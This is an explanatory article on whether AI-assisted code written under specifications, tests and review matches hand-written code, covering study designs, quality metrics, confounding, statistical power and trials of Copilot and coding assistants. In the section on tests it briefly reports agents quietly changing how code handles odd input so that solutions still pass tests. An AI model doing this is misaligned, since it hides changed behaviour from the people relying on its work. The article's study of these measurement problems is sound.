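# Is AI-assisted code written under a disciplined process as good as hand-written code?

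## What is being compared

AI-assisted programming is the practice of writing software with help from a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to generate more of either on request. Many programmers now have such models write all their code. Critics worry about whether this code works and whether someone else can still change it a year later. A common reply is that quality depends on method, and that if programmers write down what they want, check the design, test and review the code, and have the AI revise it, the result will be as good as hand-written code, meaning code a person writes without generative AI. This reply combines several claims that need different evidence, and separating them requires some background on how code gets into a project, what the tools do and how people use them.

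### How a change gets into a project

A small programming job might be to limit how many requests each customer can send to an online shop's ordering system per minute, which programmers call rate limiting. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. A programmer copies the code, writes the change, runs it and fixes what is broken. She also writes tests, small programs that run the code on a known input and check the result against the right answer. If the limit is sixty requests, one test sends sixty-one and checks that the last is refused.

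When everything works on her machine, she opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes for others to review. A server runs all the project's tests. A colleague reads the lines she added and removed, asks about one of them, and perhaps sends the change back. Once the colleague approves, someone merges the change into the main code.

Merged code stays in the codebase, often for years, while other people read it, repair it and build on it. Much of the argument about AI code concerns those years, which nobody can observe when the code is merged.

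### Completion, chat and agents

A coding assistant is any AI tool that helps write code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) sorts these tools into three generations, using a scheme from the writers Kim and Yegge.

Line completion is the oldest form of AI coding assistance. GitHub released Copilot, the best-known example, in 2021. As the programmer types, the tool proposes the next few words or fills in a function, and the programmer accepts or keeps typing. In that form, Copilot worked from the nearby code and had little access to the rest of the project. Chat followed with OpenAI's ChatGPT in November 2022. A programmer could now ask in plain English for a whole function, paste the answer into the project and ask again if it failed. Editors such as Cursor later built in chat.

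The third generation is the coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and revises its work with little human input. Anthropic introduced its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex came a little later. The programmer gives the agent a goal, such as "add rate limiting to the ordering system", and the agent drafts a plan, carries it out and runs the tests. It uses any failures to correct the code and repeats the process until it reaches a stopping condition. *Agentic Programming* (2026), by the software engineer Martin Fowler, describes agents working this way for long stretches, following saved guidelines, before a person reviews the code and test results.

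With line completion, someone at least glances at each line as it goes in. An agent can deliver thousands of lines that no person has read, so someone must decide how much to check. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports research by Annie Vella on how 158 professional engineers used AI, in which they described a shift from creating code to verifying it. Vella calls the new work of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering".

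Agents also worked poorly at first. The programmer Simon Willison did not use Claude Code daily for most of 2025 because it needed correcting too often. His *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) dates the improvement to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and the agent's first result was usually right. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December", in a post that Willison copied to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). These are the impressions of two enthusiasts, but measurements also suggest improvement. The evaluation group METR tests public models on skills relevant to AI research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those skills are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. OpenAI, which sells coding agents, estimated that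 agents finished 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

OpenAI's figures count finished tasks, and an agent can finish a task with code that is hard to maintain. The figures do show how quickly evidence on this subject becomes outdated. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024 and note that it predates agents. Findings from that year are about code completion and chat.

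### From vibe coding to a disciplined process

Developers can use the same tool in very different ways. The simplest is one-shot generation, in which the developer makes a single request and accepts the model's first answer. This is easy to study because a researcher needs only a list of tasks and a model. Borg and colleagues note that research on chat tools has mostly looked at the code produced, and much less at how developers worked with the tool.

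In vibe coding, a person revises code through conversation with an AI but judges it only by whether the program seems to work. Karpathy coined the term in a February 2025 post, which Willison (2025) quotes in full in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. The idea was to "fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy accepted every change without reading it, pasted error messages back in without comment, and, if a bug persisted, asked for random changes until it went away. He recommended this for throwaway weekend projects.

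People soon stretched "vibe coding" to cover nearly all programming with AI. Willison objected within weeks that programming with AI is ordinary software development if you have reviewed the code, tested it and could explain it to somebody else. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), Fowler likewise keeps the term for code that nobody looks at, and uses "agentic programming" when people care about the code's structure. By February 2026 Karpathy also had a separate name for the professional version, "agentic engineering", in a post that gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026) reprints.

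*Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and found that they disagree about how much review vibe coding involves. Its minimum definition therefore requires only that a person states what they want in ordinary language and a model writes and revises the code. In the narrowest sense of the term, which describes Karpathy's practice, people read little or none of the code and judge it by how it behaves. A bad result for "vibe coding" could thus concern unread code or code that a careful engineer checked line by line. Only 58 of the 146 sources classed as directly about the practice were empirical studies or tool evaluations. Most of the others were experience reports and opinion pieces.

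A disciplined process, at the far end, is a workflow with some or all of the following steps, which are easiest to see in the rate limiter example.

In a disciplined process, someone writes a specification, which describes the intended behaviour. For example, each customer can make sixty requests a minute, then gets an error message with the time to try again. If a team approves the specification before an agent implements it, the practice is called specification-driven development. An architectural review checks how the change fits the structure of the whole system, not whether it works. Tests compare the code's behaviour with the specification. Automatic checks flag known bad patterns, often by static analysis, which inspects code without running it. In code review, a colleague or another AI model reads the change itself. Revision fixes the problems found in the other steps. When an AI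 revises its own code over repeated rounds, researchers call this iterative refinement. Any step is a gate if a change cannot proceed without passing it.

The rate limiter shows why a team might want architectural review as well as testing. Suppose the agent stores each customer's request count in the server's memory. The shop runs three servers and spreads requests among them, so each server keeps its own count, and a customer can send up to three times the limit. The code passes its tests because a test on one machine can't reveal this. A colleague who knows the system would probably spot the problem quickly if asked to review the design.

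A tired human programmer could make the same mistake, and the same review would catch it. None of these steps is specific to AI, and programming teams used most of them long before Copilot. This complicates the claim that a process makes AI code as good as hand-written code, because the process should improve hand-written code as well.

### Three questions that sound like one

People who ask whether disciplined AI coding "works" may be asking any of three questions. Is AI code written under a disciplined process better than AI code written without one? Is AI code as good as hand-written code? Is AI code written under a disciplined process as good as code written by hand under the same process?

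The answers can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. A researcher collects forty small jobs like the rate limiter, has both AI and people do them with and without a specification, tests and review, and counts how many solutions pass hidden tests.

| | Without a process | With a process |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code | 22 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| People write it by hand | 30 of 40 | 37 of 40 |

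If she runs only the top row, she learns that the process improves AI's result from 22 to 34. This is useful to a team that already uses AI and wonders whether the extra steps are worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether AI does as well as people, because no people took part.

Whether AI code matches hand-written code depends on the process used on each side, and the question fixes neither. When neither group has a disciplined process, people win 30 to 22. When only the AI has one, it wins 34 to 30. A headline that AI now beats human programmers would then be accurate but misleading, because the AI had a specification, tests and a reviewer, and the people had none of these. When both have the same help, people win 37 to 34. This last comparison is the relevant one for a team with good habits that is deciding whether to let agents write its code. It is also the most laborious to run, because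 it needs skilled people to do the same jobs by hand under the full process.

Even the complete table doesn't specify who the people are or how much time each side gets. The people might be students or engineers with ten years in that codebase. A disciplined process takes human hours, so a fair test has to settle whether the two sides get equal time or only the same steps. The choice matters because many managers would accept AI that reached 34 in a tenth of the time.

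Real studies usually fill in two of the four cells. Borg and colleagues had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with an AI assistant and some without, and then new developers extended those solutions with no AI at all. This is a good way to find out whether code from people who used an assistant is harder for others to change. Since the two groups differed in the tool and not in any prescribed set of specifications or reviews, the results leave open whether a process would have helped either one. (The lead author works at CodeScene, which sells code-analysis software, and one of the quality measures was CodeScene's own score.)

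### Why the design of a study matters

The second half of that experiment was randomised, meaning that chance decided which new developer received which piece of code. Random assignment makes the groups similar, apart from luck, in everything, including experience and traits nobody thought to measure. With enough people, a clear difference in the outcome must therefore come from what the researcher varied.

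Controlled experiments are less realistic than everyday programming. Volunteers work for a few hours on a task that someone chose for them, and the tools have changed by the time the paper appears. Comparison groups are also getting harder to find. Borg and colleagues suspect that theirs may be one of the last studies with a large sample of developers whose habits AI had not already changed.

Observational studies record how people work without assigning them a method. Their samples can be very large, and the projects are real. One such study, by Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, covers more than 10,000 developers. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) reports its main findings that greater AI use was associated with 98% more merged pull requests, but also with 91% more time in review and 9% more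 defects per developer.

AI may have caused the defects, but a hard deadline could also explain them if the teams facing it were the ones that used AI, since rushed teams make more mistakes with any tool. This is called confounding. A third factor, here the deadline, affects both who uses the tool and how the work turns out, so its effect is mistaken for the tool's. Confounding can also make AI look better than it is. If developers give agents the easy tasks and keep the hard ones, the agents' changes will look cleaner partly because the tasks were easier. Collecting more data does not remove the bias if the new data is biased in the same way. Researchers can compare similar cases, or follow one project before and after it adopts a tool, but they can only adjust for differences they have recorded.

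This problem is worse when the question is about process. Díaz and colleagues also cite the 2025 report from DORA, a research programme on software delivery, which concluded that AI amplifies what a team already is. In another instalment of *Fragments* (2026), Fowler draws much the same lesson from a talk by Laura Tacho, who studies how companies use AI and finds that their experiences differ so much that an average describes almost nobody. If that is right, the teams that write specifications and review every change are mostly teams that were already careful, with good tests and senior people. Their AI code will look better than that of sloppier teams, but we can't tell how much of the gap the specifications produced.

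Researchers can avoid that problem by leaving teams out. They give one model the same task twice, with and without a single step of the process, so any consistent difference comes from that step. But the tasks tend to be small, with answers a computer can check, and no one has to maintain the code afterwards. In case reports, engineers describe large systems that agents built over months, in detail that laboratory tasks lack. But there is no second version of the project for comparison, and people are more likely to write up successes than failures.

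## How code quality is measured

The current edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023) lists nine characteristics of software quality: functional suitability (the software does what its users need), performance efficiency, compatibility with other systems, interaction capability (formerly usability), reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility (formerly portability) and safety, which is new in this edition (arc42, *ISO/IEC 25010*). Companion standards cover how to measure them.

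Research on AI code concentrates on whether the code works, whether it is secure and whether people can maintain it. Maintainability is the hardest of these to measure. For their experiment on AI assistants, Borg and colleagues used the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new circumstances. That edition divides maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. Because the modifications happen later, researchers who want a measurement now have to use a proxy and hope that it predicts the later effort.

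Code quality can be measured in many ways. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito et al., 2026) describes a planned large comparison of agent and human code, which has no results yet. The plan started with 725 raw measurements from six analysis tools. Merging duplicates and dropping three of the tools still left 110 measures related to maintainability. Even if the two kinds of code were identical, they would differ "significantly" on five or six of these measures on average by chance alone, at the usual 5% threshold, so it is easy to find some measure on which AI code looks worse or better.

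### Tests and defects

The most common measure of whether code works is the resolve rate, the share of tasks whose solution passes the task's tests. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on benchmarks made from past problems in real projects. Each task includes a description, the code from before the problem was fixed and a set of tests. A solution must pass the tests that the old code failed and still pass those that it passed, which checks that the solution broke nothing else.

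Passing tests shows only that the code behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover. Patel and colleagues describe agents that quietly change how code treats odd input, for instance by returning an empty default where the human version raised an error. If no test sends that input, both versions pass. Tests can also fail correct code, for instance when a test expects one exact message and the solution words it differently. Resolve rates also depend heavily on the tasks. In the same study, MiniMax M2.5, a 2026 model, resolved about 75% of one benchmark's tasks and 44% of another's when it built on human code, so a resolve rate means little unless the benchmark is named.

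Defects are the faults that turn up after release despite testing, and researchers usually count them from bug reports. This count misses bugs that nobody has noticed, and heavily used features collect more reports than obscure ones. Larger programs have more bugs, so researchers often report defect density, the number of defects per 1,000 lines of code.

This division can make AI code look better just because it is longer. Suppose a person writes a feature in 50 lines with 1 defect, and an AI writes the same feature in 150 lines with 2 defects. The person's code has 1 ÷ 50 × 1,000 = 20 defects per 1,000 lines, and the AI's has 2 ÷ 150 × 1,000 = 13.3. The AI's defect density is a third lower, even though its version has twice as many defects and gives the next programmer three times as much code to read.

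Defects per feature is normally the better measure for a team that wants the feature. Defect density would be fairer if the extra 100 lines did something useful, such as handling errors that the person's version ignored. But padding any code with harmless lines lowers its defect density, along with every other per-line figure, such as warnings, code smells or security weaknesses per line.

### Inspecting code without running it

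Researchers often use static analysis because a tool can check millions of lines without anyone reading them. The most widely used tool is SonarQube, which checks code against hundreds of rules. It estimates how long each violation would take to fix, adds up the estimates for a file, and divides the total by the time the file should have taken to write, assuming about half an hour per line. A file with a result of 5% or less is rated A for maintainability, and one over 50% is rated E.

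*Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) shows how misleading SonarQube's maintainability rating can be. The rating compares estimated repair time with estimated writing time, so a couple of trivial violations can give a tiny file a poor rating. One five-line Java class broke three rules, including one against leaving a certain block of code empty. SonarQube estimated the repair at 35 minutes, 23% of the estimated writing time, and gave the class a D, though human experts had judged it maintainable. Across 304 files, experts agreed with only 11% of the files that SonarQube rated hard to maintain. Tornhill founded CodeScene, which sells a competing tool, and Borg leads research there. But an earlier comparison of six tools by Lenarduzzi and colleagues, which the paper cites, also ranked SonarQube last for precision. If a study finds more SonarQube issues in AI code, those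 issues may be mostly broken naming conventions.

Code smells are patterns that often signal a deeper design problem. Typical examples are deeply nested logic, a God Class (one class that does far too much), and Feature Envy (code that mostly works on data belonging elsewhere). Code smells are closer to what programmers complain about than naming rules are. However, the threshold for "far too much" varies between tools, so two tools can give different results for the same file.

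Cyclomatic complexity, which McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. For an ordinary function this is the number of decisions plus one. Here is a short function for the online shop's rate limiter:

```python
def may_proceed(customer, counts):
    if customer.is_staff:
        return True
    total = 0
    for n in counts:
        total = total + n
    if total >= 60:
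        return False
    return True
```

The function lets staff through, adds up the requests each server has received from the customer in the past minute, and refuses further requests once the total reaches sixty. Its two conditions and one loop count as three decisions, so its complexity is 3 + 1 = 4. The 1 is for the single path through code without any decisions.

Small rewrites change this number and leave the behaviour alone. Replacing the last three lines with `return total < 60` gives the same answers and a complexity of 3. Moving the loop into a function of its own leaves the main function at 3 and the new one at 2, so the worst function looks simpler while the total rises to 5. McCabe's count also ignores nesting. Three conditions in a row score the same as three inside one another, although the nested version is harder to follow. (A newer measure, cognitive complexity, adds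 a penalty for nesting.)

Duplication is the share of code that appears in more than one place. If three teams have each copied the same sixty-request limit into their own code, someone who raises it to a hundred has to find every copy. The evidence that duplication causes problems is weaker than this example suggests. *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, by Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, summarizes several older studies. In two Java projects, only 36% of the duplicated code needed to change together. Copies that people had changed inconsistently contained more faults than average in Java and C# systems, but not in a COBOL one. A study of four open-source projects found that most defective code had no significant link to duplication. A rise in duplication is a reason to examine the code more closely, but it is weak evidence that quality has fallen.

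The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) assigns a number to each type of security weakness. For example, CWE-798 is a password or key written directly into the code, and CWE-89 is a database query built in a way that lets an attacker alter it. Counting weaknesses by class shows which mistakes a tool makes, which a single total would hide. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched 1.35 million lines from public pull requests for text patterns typical of eight classes. A match is only a suspected weakness, because nobody has shown that an attacker could exploit it. The study's first pattern for unsafe file paths also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that class about 150-fold before the correction. Text patterns also can't detect missing code, such as a user permission check that a programmer or agent forgot to write.

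### Do static measures predict the real cost?

The main objection to these measures is that they may only reflect the number of lines of code. Long files have more branches and more code smells, and they also take more work and collect more bugs. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) describes the critics' argument that size is the only code metric that helps predict maintenance, and that McCabe's cyclomatic complexity adds nothing once size is controlled for.

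Testing this requires holding size constant. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) treats partial correlation as the standard method. It removes the part of the metric and the part of the maintenance outcome that size accounts for, then checks whether the remainders are still correlated. When El Emam and colleagues controlled for size, most metrics in a well-known family were no longer associated with faults.

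Many researchers have tried to correct for size by dividing the metric by the number of lines. *Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this on about 730,000 Java methods (named blocks of code, like the function above) from 47 open-source projects and found that the divided figure still depends on size. Part of the reason is arithmetic. A two-line method with no decisions has a complexity of 1, or 50 per 100 lines, while a forty-line method with a complexity of 8 has 20 per 100 lines, so the trivial method looks worse.

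The same study also provides the best evidence for the metrics. Chowdhury and colleagues used regression to estimate each metric's contribution with method size held fixed, and the metrics did help predict which methods people would change most, though by varying amounts. Nesting depth, for example, worked better for small methods than for large ones. But frequent change is only a stand-in for effort, and a method can change often because the business keeps asking for new things.

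Sjøberg and colleagues measured maintenance effort directly, a decade before ChatGPT. They hired six professional developers to maintain four Java systems that different companies had built to the same specification. Each developer worked for three to four weeks, while a plug-in in the code editor recorded how long they spent on each file. Across the 298 files that the developers modified, none of the 12 code smells studied was associated with significantly more effort after adjustment for file size and number of changes, and one, Refused Bequest, was associated with less.

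This is hard evidence against taking smell counts at face value, but I wouldn't — 

with only six developers in the sample — stretch it into proof that smells are harmless. The adjustment may also remove too much. If a smelly file forces developers into extra rounds of changes, then holding the number of changes constant hides part of the harm. Soh and colleagues later reanalysed the same data by activity and found that smells mattered more than file size when developers were editing and navigating code. A review of 38 studies, *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, found that design-level smells go with faults more consistently than smells inside single methods, but that the effect of smells on measured effort is inconsistent once size and churn enter the analysis.

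CodeScene sells a score called CodeHealth, which starts at 10 for each file and drops for each of about 25 code smells found, to a minimum of 1. CodeScene currently classes scores of 9 and above as healthy and scores below 4 as "alert". Several studies of AI code use CodeHealth, but most of its validation comes from people who work for CodeScene.

The best-known figures come from *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which analysed 30,737 files in 39 commercial codebases belonging to CodeScene users. Alert files averaged 3.70 bug reports and healthy files 0.25, hence the often-repeated "15 times more defects". Resolving an issue in an alert file took 124% longer. But the defect figure is per file, and alert files are probably longer. If they were ten times as long as healthy files, they would have only about 1.5 times as many defects per line. *Code Red* also found that CodeHealth correlated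 more strongly with development time (−0.58) than the number of added lines did (0.13), but comparing these correlations does not hold size constant.

*Increasing, not Diminishing* (Borg, Pruvost and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that added 40 more projects, weakens the claim considerably. CodeHealth explained only 3.8% of the variation between files in defects and 0.6% in development time, without any control for file size. This is compatible with the factor of 15, because only about 1% of files are in the alert band and at least half score a perfect 10. CodeHealth identifies a few very bad files but doesn't help explain why one clean-looking file has bugs and another has none. Borg and colleagues also argue that going from very good to excellent code brings the largest gains, but with so little variation explained, this is at best a suggestion.

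Another way to validate a score is to compare it with expert opinion. In *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, Borg and colleagues used 304 Java files, each rated by at least three professionals. The AUC in the table is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC | Flagged files that experts also found hard to maintain |
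|---|---|---|
| CodeHealth | 0.95 | 89% |
| Counting lines (over 275 is bad) | 0.95 | 87% |
| Microsoft's Maintainability Index | 0.89 | 64% |
| Average individual expert | 0.83 | not reported |
| SonarQube's maintainability rating | 0.60 | 11% |

Counting lines matched expert judgement as well as CodeHealth did. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply, fairly, that a line count doesn't show a developer what to fix. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), the same research group wrote that CodeHealth matches human judgement better than competing metrics, without mentioning the line count. The experts disagreed substantially about 17% of the files, and their dislike of long files doesn't prove that long files cost more.

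In October 2026, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues had AI models review and repair 465 agent-written pull requests (*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*). Among pull requests of equal size, each additional CodeHealth point was associated with a 3.5% to 6.1% lower token cost, depending on the model. The association disappeared when they adjusted for file length. They interpret length as the mechanism, meaning that unhealthy code costs more because its files are long. Their data also fit the reading that length is what matters and the code smells are incidental. A difference in CodeHealth between AI and hand-written code is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports file length.

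### What happens to the code afterwards

Other measures record what people do with a change. One is reviewer acceptance, the share of pull requests that a project merges. In Kraishan's data, which run from December 2024 to July 2025, projects merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 76% of those from people and 43% of those from GitHub Copilot. A merge shows that somebody was satisfied with the change at the time, but projects sometimes reject good code because they don't want the feature, and merge bad code that nobody has read. A tool that opens a pull request only after its user has approved the result will also have a higher acceptance rate than one that opens it at the start.

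Churn is meant to catch code that people soon have to redo. Kraishan counts the later changes to a pull request's most-changed file within 90 days and divides by the number of lines in the pull request. Claude Code had by far the lowest churn on this measure, with a median of 0.5 later changes per 100 lines against 5.3 for people. But its median pull request was also about nine and a half times as long, at 495 lines against 52, so dividing by length could account for nearly all of its roughly elevenfold advantage. Without the division, the difference from human code was negligible. Low churn is also ambiguous, because people may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to touch it.

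The revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undoes, is harder to dismiss because few people undo a change that works. Kraishan finds reverts by looking for messages that announce one, which misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without announcing it. The method as described also doesn't check that the revert concerns the pull request under study, so it may count reverts of other people's work in frequently edited files. That might be why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. Since only merged changes count, a project with strict reviewers will have fewer reverts whoever writes its code.

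Studies usually report yes-or-no outcomes like this as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Codex's revert rate of 6.1% gives odds of 0.061 ÷ 0.939 = 0.065, and the human rate of 11.5% gives odds of 0.115 ÷ 0.885 = 0.130. The odds ratio is 0.065 ÷ 0.130 = 0.50. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.57, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in the tasks could still explain it.

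When an event is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two rates, here 6.1 ÷ 11.5 = 0.53, and "about half as often" is a fair summary. For common events, the odds ratio exaggerates the difference. If one group's code passes its tests 80% of the time and another's 60%, the odds are 4 and 1.5, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7, although the better group's code passes only 1.33 times as often. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the event is. One revert in 2,000 changes against one in 1,000 also gives about 0.5, but no team would care about a difference that small.

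The time the next developer needs to change the code is the measure closest to the definition of maintainability. Borg and colleagues used it in their experiment on AI assistants. Such experiments are expensive because developers differ greatly in speed, so a study needs many of them. Volunteers are also new to the code, while most maintenance is done by people who know the system. Researchers can avoid the expense by taking times from company records, but these are less precise. For example, when a change touched several files, Tornhill and Borg's method assigned the full time to each file.

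Patel and colleagues used an agent in place of the next developer, giving it a follow-up task on top of either human or agent code and recording whether it succeeded. Agents failed more often on top of agent code, and cyclomatic complexity and the other static measures did not explain the difference. An agent costs little to run on a thousand tasks, but code that makes an agent fail may not cause problems for a person. The study did not test people building on agent code because that would have required too many developers.

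## Randomised experiments with developers

Borg and colleagues ran their experiment between October 2024 and January 2025, and they describe it as the first randomised trial of the maintainability of AI-assisted code. The participants mostly used GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none of them handed the whole task to an agent.

### Handing the code to a stranger

Volunteers played consultants working on an invented company's recipe website, which had about 2,000 lines of Java in 47 files. Consultants from the software firm Equal Experts had deliberately made the code mediocre, with a planted bug and patchy tests. In the first phase, each developer fixed the bug and added a filter for a recipe's total time, with or without an AI assistant. The instructions asked for code that was "easy to read and maintain" and left the rest to the developer's judgement. In the second phase, a new developer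 received one of the solutions from the first phase and added a filter for cost per serving, without AI. A solution counted only if it passed a set of acceptance tests.

Of 449 people who signed up, 151 finished. The first phase produced 39 solutions written with AI and 37 written by hand. In the second phase, developers were randomly assigned to work on either AI-assisted or hand-written code. Of the 75 who finished, 40 worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on hand-written code.

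| Second phase | AI-assisted code | Hand-written code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to add the filter | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth afterwards | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 points) |
| Self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

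None of these differences was statistically significant. The times are especially noisy because almost half of the 151 participants worked in several sittings, which made their recorded times unusable. Borg and colleagues mostly used those participants' own estimates instead.

They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the size of an effect and updates it with the data. This gave one small positive result. When the first developer was a habitual AI user, CodeHealth (the 1-to-10 score from Borg's employer, CodeScene) was 0.10 higher after the second developer's changes, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.19. The estimate held under both optimistic and pessimistic starting assumptions. The matching estimate for time gave a 76% probability that AI-assisted code was quicker to extend, but this fell below 40% under a pessimistic starting assumption.

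The 0.10 gain is small, since having a first developer with advanced Java skills instead of a beginner raised the score by 0.16. The score is also an average over the whole codebase, weighted by file size, so adding a lot of clean code raises it even if the old code doesn't improve. One first-phase participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library, and got the second-highest score of that phase. A second-phase developer then worked on that solution, so some of the gain may come from the amount of code added.

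The results for individual code smells look less reassuring than the average. Among developers who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex method worse, against 31% of those who extended hand-written code. Developers in the AI-assisted group also added a long compound condition more often (18% against 3%). But they removed complex methods more often (20% against 9%) and were less likely to pass bare numbers and strings between methods, which CodeScene also counts as a smell. Borg and colleagues compared nearly twenty such changes, and with groups this small a few large gaps will appear by chance.

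In the first phase, developers with AI finished 30.7% sooner at the median. Habitual AI users finished sooner still, by 56% in one part of the paper and 60% in another. But Borg and colleagues assigned the groups by stated preference, because people who dislike their assigned method tend to ignore it. They gave AI to the 118 volunteers who used it regularly and liked it, and drew the hand-coding group at random from everyone else. The AI group contained more Java beginners and may have differed in ways the study didn't ask about, so the time saving can't be credited to the tool alone.

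The same choice limits the second phase, because new developers received code at random but the people who wrote it had not been randomly assigned to use AI. The trial therefore compares the work of AI enthusiasts using AI with the work of other people coding by hand. The Bayesian analysis adjusts for the first developer's self-rated Java skill and AI habits, but not for how careful they were. The AI group included more beginners, yet its code was no harder to extend, which is mildly favourable to AI.

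### What 75 people can detect

A result of "no significant difference" depends heavily on how many people took part. Researchers usually express the size of a difference as d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary within a group. In the table above, the CodeHealth gap of 0.05 corresponds to d = 0.28, so the standard deviation was about 0.18. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

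Power is the chance that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Most researchers aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. With n people in each group, the gap between the two averages varies by chance with a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. The observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If d is the true gap in standard deviations, then d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so each group needs n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d² people, or about 16/d².

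| True effect (d) | People needed per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 37 | about 75 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |

Borg and colleagues planned for 128 people in the second phase but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They say the result is evidence against large effects but is inconclusive about smaller ones.

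The intervals in the results table show that the data on time are compatible with AI-assisted code saving the next developer an hour and a half, and also with it adding 38 minutes to 173, a 22% increase. A company would notice if its maintenance work took that much longer.

Showing that AI-assisted code is "as good as" hand-written code requires a non-inferiority test, in which the researcher decides in advance how much worse would still be acceptable and then checks whether the whole interval stays within that margin. If the margin were 20% more time, about 35 minutes here, the experiment would narrowly fail the test, because the interval reaches 38 minutes. On CodeHealth, the worst case in the interval is a loss of 0.03 points, which would pass any sensible margin. This trial therefore supports "no worse" for one static score but not for the time people spent, which is the closer measure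 of maintainability.

A non-inferiority trial would also need 400 people per group, by the same formula, if the two kinds of code are equally good and the margin is 0.2 standard deviations. Only a third of the people Borg and colleagues invited to the second phase finished it. At that rate, getting 800 finishers would mean inviting about 2,400 people to spend an afternoon working on a recipe website they didn't write.

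Large trials have mostly measured speed. Borg and colleagues summarise three field experiments in which Cui and colleagues gave Copilot to a random share of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company for two to eight months. Developers with Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The only quality measure was how often the software built successfully. The success rate fell significantly at Accenture, but the pooled data showed no difference. A successful build shows that the parts fit together, which is a weak test of quality.

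### Trials that graded the code

A researcher can grade the code as soon as it is finished instead of waiting for a second developer. GitHub, which sells Copilot, ran the best-known trial of this type. It recruited 243 developers with at least five years of Python experience, randomly gave half of them Copilot, and asked everyone to write part of a web server for restaurant reviews. It received 202 valid submissions, 104 with Copilot and 98 without. GitHub doesn't name the model but dates the work to two years after Copilot's public release, or roughly 2024.

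Developers with Copilot were 53.2% more likely to pass all ten of GitHub's tests. GitHub first published a figure of 56%, then removed an invalid submission and revised its numbers. Edelman, who had suggested the study, repeats the 56% figure in *Impact of GitHub Copilot on code quality*. Other developers then reviewed the code without knowing whether its author had used Copilot. They marked 4.63 "code errors" per submission with Copilot and 5.35 without, in programs of about 85 lines. GitHub used "code errors" to mean faults that make code harder to read, such as inconsistent names, long lines and missing documentation, rather than bugs. Reviewers also rated the Copilot code 2% to 4% higher for readability, reliability, maintainability and concision, and were 5% more likely to approve it.

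GitHub's Copilot trial has the strengths of random assignment and blind review, and its gains in readability are believable because they are modest. Its headline result, that developers with Copilot were 53% more likely to pass all ten tests, is harder to trust. GitHub writes that its reviewers were "the 25 developers" whose code passed every test. If only 25 of the 202 passed, about 15 or 16 had Copilot and 9 or 10 did not. A gap like that arises by chance about a quarter of the time, yet GitHub reports odds of less than one in a hundred. Perhaps more people passed and only 25 of them did reviews. The review totals are odd too. GitHub counts 1,293 reviews and at least ten for each submission, which covers at most 129 of the 202 programs, and it doesn't explain how it chose them.

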